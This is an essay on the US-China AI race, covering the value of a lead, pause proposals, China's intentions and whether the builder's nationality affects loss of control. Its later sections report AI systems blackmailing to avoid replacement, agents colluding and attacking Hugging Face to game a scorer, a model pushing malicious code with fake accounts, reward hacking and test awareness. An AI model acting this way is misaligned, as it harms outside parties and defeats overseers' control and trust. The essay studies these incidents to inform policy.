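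This is a little more open to a pause than the essay from a week earlier. The two statements are consistent if his main objection is to one side pausing alone, since a verified global pause would not let an authoritarian state develop powerful AI first. His other objection, that a pause delays the benefits of AI, applies just as much to a global pause, but he seems to think the extra time for safety research would be worth the delay.

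### What has to be true of the lead

The argument depends on four conditions: the lead must be long enough to be useful, it must last until the dangerous systems arrive, the leader must know roughly how long it is, and the leader must spend it on safety.

The lead developers need depends on how hard alignment is. They barely need one if alignment turns out to be easy, and no plausible lead is long enough if it takes decades. Spending a lead changes the outcome only between these extremes, when some extra months or years would turn failure into success. Amodei's hope for an "extra year or two" places the problem in that range. But in a passage of the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If democracies may slow down only by the amount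 of their lead, a 12-month lead would just about cover the one-year delay, and any further delay would have to come from slowing China down.

Lifland thinks the shortfall is far larger, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He would reverse Amodei's order by pausing AI research as soon as possible, which would also show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would fall back on the lead, going ahead as slowly as possible without losing to China, only if those talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race.

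The second condition, that the lead lasts, depends partly on security, as Aschenbrenner saw, and also on timing. A leader that slows down early, while models are too weak to teach researchers much, has less of its lead left later, so it has good reason to save the lead for the most dangerous period. But this reasoning can justify putting off the slowdown at every stage, and if progress speeds up, the right moment might last only weeks.

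Slowing down may shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. If Chinese developers advance partly by distilling American models, a six-month American delay would slow them too, because they would have to wait longer for new models to copy. The more they depend on distillation, the longer the United States can delay without losing its lead, provided that they don't use the time to become less dependent.

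American developers also have to know how far ahead they are. In *2028*, Anthropic estimated a lead of "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. If the lead is somewhere between 6 and 12 months, for example, and losing it would be a disaster, developers can safely spend at most six. The estimates may also become less accurate, because they rest largely on the models that Chinese companies release, and Anthropic sees those companies starting to keep their best ones private. If they are, the lead is shorter than it appears.

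Using the lead for safety may be the hardest condition to meet, because no single company owns the national lead. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer and two months ahead of OpenAI, a two-month delay would end its lead at home while seven months of the national lead remained. The companies could use the rest only by slowing down together, which is the purpose of Amodei's second step. David Sacks, by then out of the White House, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they believed their models were dangerous. They could, but they would lose their positions to any company that didn't slow down.

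Amodei's critics doubt that companies will give up much of their lead for safety unless they are forced to. Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. It also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. When Anthropic adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days in November, Häggström was nearly speechless at how short it was (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Amodei can answer part of this criticism, since he wants a law that binds all the frontier companies, including his own. But until there is one, each company decides for itself how much of its lead to give up.

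### If AI is so hard to control, why build it first?

The most obvious objection is that the same essays say both that powerful AI may escape human control and that democracies must have it first. Bauschard calls this a contradiction, because Amodei describes AI systems as potentially uncontrollable when he writes about safety but as obedient tools of a government when he writes about China.

Bauschard is only partly right, because the Amodei passage he quotes mentions both dangers. Amodei expects Chinese projects to neglect alignment problems that American companies are "carefully preventing", and he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily even if its systems stayed under control.

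Amodei's fuller reply, in the November essay, is that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. If he is right, it is consistent to call AI dangerous and also want the most careful developer in front. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also consistent, because the United States would gain nothing by beating China to a system that nobody can control.

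Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the same idea with numbers. He supposes that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance is 70%. If it drops out, the chance falls to 60%. Slowing everyone down might raise it above 80%. On these numbers, it is rational for Anthropic to ask for a general slowdown but refuse to stop alone.

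The reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that American developers are more careful. Amodei's own essay gives some reason to doubt this, because the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, so "carefully preventing" is a generous description. The second is that taking part in the race doesn't change the odds. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, its own chance of a good outcome might drop to 65% and its rivals' to 50%. The overall chance would then be 57.5%, and the world would have been slightly safer if Anthropic had stayed out.

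Amodei recognises the problem. He says his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors have to copy to attract staff and customers, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He admits that this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic draws others into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei thinks the example has done more good than the acceleration has done harm, and cites Anthropic's track record as evidence.

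## The case against racing

Amodei wants democracies to gain a lead and then use it carefully. Two groups of critics think pursuing that lead is a mistake, for different reasons. The first believes the United States and China are racing towards AI that nobody can control, so both will lose no matter who finishes first. The second sees no single race to win and worries that American talk of a race could start one.

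### An arms race or a suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist whose MIT group works on AI safety, replied to Amodei's plan for an entente of democracies in the month it appeared. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that if the West scales up AI quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because, unlike an ordinary arms race, it has no winner. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, he argued, so both sides lose as soon as either builds it.

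Winning the race would be worth something if developers learned to control AGI before they built it, but Tegmark thought this highly unlikely. Companies were spending far less on control than on capability, and he compared most alignment work to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI smarter than people could take over, and differ from him only in expecting to keep control. Tegmark was prepared to wait another couple of decades, while Amodei by 2026 was hoping for an extra year or two to work on alignment.

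In the meantime, Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help people accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. Nobody could deploy AGI until its developer had shown quantitatively that it was safe, just as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, and then to push everyone else to adopt them.

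It would be hard to decide which systems count as tools. By 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents for much of the work Tegmark had in mind, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking it to. The comparison with drugs also fails because banning an unsafe drug protects a country's own patients whatever other countries do, while a country that bans uncontrollable AGI is still in danger if somebody else builds it. Self-interest is enough only if each government is convinced that it would lose control of its own system and so would gain nothing by being first. Tegmark is nearly certain that governments would lose control, but most governments aren't.

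### Turning the argument for racing on itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to make their case without that certainty. Their title refers to proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, an idea that a congressional advisory commission on China endorsed in 2024. They take no position on how hard it is to control superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that racing makes sense only under two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

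If both assumptions are true, a race could start a war. A Chinese government that expected American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear weapons would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to escape this:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and America would have no reason to race either.
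- America might hide the project, which is implausible given the size of the data centres.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be very close and America would have no safety margin to spend.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps pace if its spies can steal American AI work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

The same assumptions imply that AI would be harder to control. A lead gives a decisive advantage only if AI improves so quickly that rivals can't catch up or intervene. But at that speed, methods that controlled one generation of systems may fail on the next, and developers would have hardly any time to invent new ones. This is a problem for Brose, whose case against slowing down depends on AI improving itself that fast. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever ran it enormous power at home.

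The danger of war is the least certain part of the case against racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. That makes a preventive war less likely, but it also weakens the reason to race, because a decisive advantage becomes less likely too.

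These objections apply especially to Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted America to reach superintelligence first and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack beforehand, that America could then intimidate or disarm Beijing at an acceptable cost, and that Washington would care about safety once it had won. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

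### Why each side might still race

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. States that don't trust each other may therefore both race, even though both would be better off holding back.

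If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, then with these numbers holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a government would need only that much trust in its rival. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could work even if the methods for checking compliance were far from perfect.

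But the result depends on setting the payoff for being the only builder at 2. A government that expected to control superintelligence and dominate the world with it might set that payoff at 15, and would then race even if it were sure that the other side wouldn't. The White House's ambition of "global dominance" suggests that some officials do see a large benefit in winning. Katzke and Futerman would say that this benefit is mostly an illusion, because the winner would probably lose control, start a war or wreck its own democracy. So they can't avoid the question of how likely loss of control is, since their payoffs already depend on an answer.

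Even a cautious country might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which the US government considers as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so a government that cares about survival builds. The way out is to reduce the 20% risk, which requires an agreement.

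### Stopping everyone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) describe what such an agreement could require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. In arguing for a halt, they say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

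They also rank the dangers of AI by whether humanity could recover from them. They think humanity would probably survive the wars, new biological weapons and police states that AI could lead to, though these could be catastrophes without precedent. It could not recover from AI systems that permanently took power away from people. A Chinese victory, however bad, therefore ranks below loss of control.

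Scher and colleagues agree with Amodei that America can't solve the problem by pausing alone. They estimate that if it did pause alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would bring in or suppress every other potential developer.

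The coalition would ban new training runs that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and restrict research that could make smaller runs more dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one even on R1's scale, possibly for decades.

The proposal openly gives up the American lead. Scher and colleagues also admit that it would sacrifice some useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk exposing sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Someone who thinks American leadership is the main protection against China will find this loss intolerable, but under a halt that worked, China wouldn't have superintelligence either, so the protection would come from the agreement instead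 of the lead. The agreement might not be enforceable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could drive countries towards a moratorium.

As a smaller step, Rendall and colleagues suggest that one country could give away whatever it learns about alignment, even without a treaty. Each state has reason to do this because none benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That precedent is encouraging, but Rendall's co-authors, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, had argued earlier that many alignment techniques could make deliberate misuse more dangerous. A China that learned to align its AI would be less likely to lose control of it and better able to use it as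 a weapon. Tegmark and Scher would probably accept that trade-off, but Bessent would not.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, questions whether there is a race at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his *The Most Dangerous Fiction*: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." In his view, the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and companies associated with the United States.

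He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. They concluded that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as their excuse.

China's published plans mostly support those who doubt that it is racing to build AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrasing is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose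 AI" than to the English idea of a machine that matches people at everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long thought about AI in a "very instrumental" way, asking what the technology can do for the party's economic, political and social goals five years from now.

China's spending also fits this account. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing to make AI efficient, get people to adopt it and build it into physical products. It also reports that when Washington relaxed its limits on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted imports to favour its own chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence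 to decide everything within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. Restricting imports makes more sense for a government preparing for a long competition.

However, the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all stated ambitions to build AGI. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, in which Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion, but having less money does not make its ambition less sincere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also quotes Xi Jinping telling China in 2018 to "occup[y] the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

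The most direct challenge to the view that China isn't racing toward AGI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but says it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". China backs large language models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, some of the robotics work that seems separate from the AGI race may be part of it.

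This is good evidence that Beijing was not running a crash programme to build AGI in the American sense, but much weaker evidence that China won't build it. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, competition between Chinese companies would carry them past the current American frontier soon after America paused, even if Xi never decided to race. Much of the evidence about Chinese opinion also predates 2026, when AI began to advance much faster, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since.

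### How talk of a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One country builds up its strength because it feels threatened, its rival sees this as aggression and does the same, and each then has real evidence that it was right to worry. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) gives a similar warning in its introduction to a collection of essays on AI and geopolitics. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing yet and think American behaviour could provoke it to start.

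There is a little direct evidence that Washington's talk of a race weakens the cautious side in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but it matches what the theory predicts.

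Those who favour racing usually reply that China would race whatever America did, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. They can point out that China published its plan to lead in AI in 2017, five years before America's broad chip controls. But a country can want to lead in AI without rushing to build superintelligence, so the plan doesn't show what China would have done if Washington had never talked about AGI. Nobody has strong evidence either way. If China would race anyway, American restraint gives up some of the lead without slowing China, but if it wouldn't, American racing brings China into the race.

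The two critical positions also conflict. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on Chinese leaders understanding what superintelligence could do and fearing it. If those leaders regard AI as something like electricity, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence suggests, they have little reason to race but also little reason to sign a treaty that would freeze a useful industry. Convincing them of the danger might win their support for a halt, or it might persuade them to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh recognizes the problem and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had had vastly different ideas of how destructive the bombs were.

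### Scott Alexander's dilemma

Some American officials seem to treat AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss safety and as a decisive one when they discuss China. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, attacked this combination in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors rich, but no country gained lasting power by being first, and every developed country now has all three. If AI is similar, a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI and could catch up by copying, so there would be no need to give up safety for speed.

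If AI could improve itself so fast that a rival with a six-month lead gained fusion power and starships overnight, being first would matter enormously. But a far more powerful version would replace each one before anyone could fix its faults, so the AI would almost certainly stop doing what its builders wanted. In that scenario, Alexander argues, alignment matters more than who wins.

David Sacks is a good test of the argument's first half because he defines winning as worldwide use of American technology. Yet when DeepSeek released R1, he said the model's success showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's safety order. Sacks could reply that market share is valuable even if it never decides anyone's fate. Arbel and Tokson agree that it is valuable, and conclude that the United States should weigh it against the harms of unsafe AI, as it does with drugs and cars. By Sacks's definition,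 falling behind for a year would mean losing sales and influence, which is a reason to limit the burden of regulation but not to treat every delay as a catastrophe.

However, the dilemma leaves out the cases between a technology like electricity and an overnight intelligence explosion. AI research might speed up over a year or two, as Aschenbrenner expects, which would make a lead valuable and still leave developers some time to test each generation. A lead can also matter briefly without an explosion, as when defenders had Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. Alexander himself acknowledges that AI might decide a war that came at the wrong time.

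Tegmark hasn't shown that being first matters only when control is hopeless, but a weaker version of his argument holds. The faster AI improves, the more a lead matters and the less time anyone has to keep AI under control, so nobody can consistently cite fast progress as a reason to beat China and then ignore it when discussing alignment. Andreessen is inconsistent in this way, because he says AI could decide who dominates the world but could never have aims of its own. Amodei and Aschenbrenner take seriously both the danger of losing to China and the danger of losing control of AI, and they disagree with Tegmark about the size of each.

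### An illustration

An invented example shows how the sizes of the risks matter. A controlled outcome is worth 1 under American leadership and *v* under Chinese leadership, where *v* depends on how bad someone thinks the latter would be. Loss of control is worth 0. If America races, people have a 70% chance of keeping control and America has a 90% chance of leading. If it slows down, the chance of control rises to 90% but the chance of leading falls to 60%.

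The value of racing is 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*), and the value of slowing down is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*).

| Value of Chinese leadership (*v*) | Racing | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.637 | 0.576 |
| 0.3 | 0.651 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.720 |

Racing is better if *v* is below about 0.31, and slowing down is better above that. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do if one thinks a Chinese-led world would be half as good as an American-led one and the other thinks it would be a tenth as good.

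They are unlikely to agree on the probabilities, though. Tegmark would consider a 70% chance of control in a race far too optimistic. If it were below 60%, slowing down would be better even if Chinese leadership were as bad as losing control. Ó hÉigeartaigh would question why America should lose so much of its lead by slowing down when China isn't racing. If the chance of leading fell only from 90% to 80%, slowing down would again be better for any *v* from 0 to 1. Brose would object that slowing down could hurt America's chance of leading more than assumed, since he thinks America may never regain a lost lead. If slowing down cut that chance to 30%, it would be better only if *v* were above about 0.64.

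The benefit of slowing down is just as uncertain. If a short delay taught researchers little and raised the chance of control only from 70% to 75%, *v* would have to be above about 0.78, so Lifland's doubts about short waiting periods matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues would reject both columns, because the halt they want would stop China too.

The value of *v* is hard to argue about because it depends on comparing two futures that nobody has seen. Katzke and Futerman's example of the cautious government sets it at 0, treating Chinese superintelligence as no better than loss of control. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If a world without superintelligence is worth 1 and China would also have a 90% chance of keeping control, the cautious government should hold back once *v* is above about 0.56.

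Alexander would put *v* close to 1. He argues that Xi imprisoned Uyghurs because he feared revolt, and that a ruler with the powers of superintelligence would have nothing to fear and more wealth than anyone could fight over. Such a ruler would need only enough decency not to ruin everything, and Alexander thinks Xi has that much. This is too confident, because a ruler who fears no revolt also has no need to please anybody, and governments persecute people for ideological reasons as well as out of fear. The later essay on Alexander's blog about safety rules and the race gives more weight to who wins.

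Some people would even make *v* negative, because they think permanent totalitarian rule would be worse than extinction. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both prominent advocates of beating China, warned about this kind of thinking in a paper with Dan Hendrycks that Rendall and colleagues quote. They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. One reason to side with Compton is that people might eventually escape even a very long tyranny, though superintelligence could make escape far harder than it was in the past.

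The illustration also assumes that China would be as likely as America to keep control of its AI. If Chinese developers were only two-thirds as likely to do so, slowing down would be better only if *v* were above about 0.47, instead of 0.31.

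## Does it matter for loss of control who builds the system?

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee about an experiment with the company's model Claude Opus 4. He said researchers made the model an assistant at a fictional firm and let it read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in tests, yet he concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

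His evidence suggests that misalignment does not depend on where a company is based. His conclusion holds only if something else does, such as whether developers look for these faults, admit them and fix them. If American developers are better at that, an American lead protects against both loss of control and Chinese misuse.

### The training methods are the same

Developers train a model rather than write its aims into it. They first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, then give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. Many problems start in this scoring stage, known as reinforcement learning. A scoring program can check that software passes its tests, but it often can't detect whether the model tampered with them. Successful tampering, which researchers call reward hacking, earns the same score as real work, so training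 makes it more likely.

That procedure does not depend on the developer's nationality, and Chinese companies use it too. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. In its January 2025 paper on the model, the company said it had not used a neural network as the scorer for an early version because the model might learn to exploit the scorer.

OpenAI found the same fault behind the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. During that run, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI also believes that its agents began exchanging forbidden messages because it had trained models to work in teams. Any company that sells AI agents wants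 them to persist with hard tasks and cooperate, so a Chinese developer has the same reasons to train its models this way.

Distillation may make the two countries' models even more alike, because a developer that copies an American model's skills may copy some of its unwanted behavior too.

A company can try to build an obedient model and train a disobedient one without noticing, so wanting control is not enough to get it. The Chinese Communist Party presumably wants to control Chinese AI at least as much as Washington wants to control American AI, but its wishes have no more effect than Washington's on what a model learns.

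Developers can still differ in how likely they are to lose control. Without making a model weaker, a careful developer can score its work better, which should make it less prone to undermine human control. The developer can also restrict the model's access to the outside world, which gives it less opportunity to do so. Both precautions take time and money. Who builds the system could therefore matter a great deal, but nationality matters only if it makes developers more willing or able to spend that time and money.

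### What happened at the leading American companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards to see their full abilities, and gave agents separate problems to solve. The 898 problems included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not allowed, and began looking together for ways to cheat the scoring program.

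Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The effort did not even help them cheat, because many agents had already had the right answers for days. They believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not.

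This is a clear case of misalignment, because no criminal or foreign government asked for the attack and OpenAI did not want it. People could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening, but that took a while. An OpenAI team had seen some of the forbidden messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

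In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had trouble with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It was also testing hacking ability, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the institute found 19 actions outside the limits of the tests, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported no real-world harm.

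Mythos 5's reasoning referred to its targets as simulated people who were part of the exercise, so it might simply have misread the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute. They recreated the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The more information they added, the more often the model agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

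Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments all supported continuing the task. They suspect the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but their evidence is indirect because they don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

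| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's five models average about 14% and OpenAI's three average 13%, but Anthropic's individual models range from 0% to 60%. You can predict very little about a model's result here from the company that built it, and probably even less from the country.

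There is reason for some caution about the low scores. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% may be a poor guide to what it would do in an easier situation. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fake.

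By searching its own records, Anthropic had by September found four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed these incidents and the British one to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

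Most of these failures happened in hacking tests with safeguards reduced or switched off, which is not how customers use the models. But on 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered ordinary work inside the company as well as tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

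Other American companies have had similar problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the Hugging Face investigators. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

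### Safe because too weak

Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It reasoned partly that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all their behaviour. But it acknowledged that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

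In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they thought, based on examples withheld from the public, that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

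An American lead may not prevent loss of control if current models are safe mostly because they are weak. The leading country will then be the first to lose that protection, while Chinese models several months behind will still have it, even if their developers are careless. A bigger American lead might just mean that the first model strong enough to escape control is American.

Clark could reply that somebody will build such a model, so it should be somebody who is looking for the danger. That is reasonable, but it makes the developer's practices much more important than the lead. There may also be little time to improve those practices. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning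 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Why an American developer might still be safer

The strongest argument for American developers is that an open society makes mistakes easier to find and harder to hide. All the incidents above could have stayed secret, but OpenAI brought the three investigators onto its premises for six days and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The British institute published an account of its failure to contain a model, and Anthropic worked with the institute on the follow-up. Other developers can now learn from what went wrong.

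A Chinese company seems less likely to let foreign critics read its agents' reasoning and publish what they found. If DeepSeek had suffered something like the Hugging Face incident, outsiders might never have learned the cause, and other Chinese companies might have repeated it.

Safety research is a weaker reason to prefer an American winner. Developers in the United States may well do more of it, but once they publish a method, Chinese developers can use it too. An American advantage has to come from things that are harder to copy, such as staff who can object in public and outsiders who can force a company to answer questions.

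Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. A Chinese engineer who gave the same warning about a national champion's AI would probably be taking a bigger risk. Press freedom also matters. When OpenAI published its investigation in August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune what the company still hadn't disclosed, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. China's government can suppress an article like that if it finds it embarrassing.

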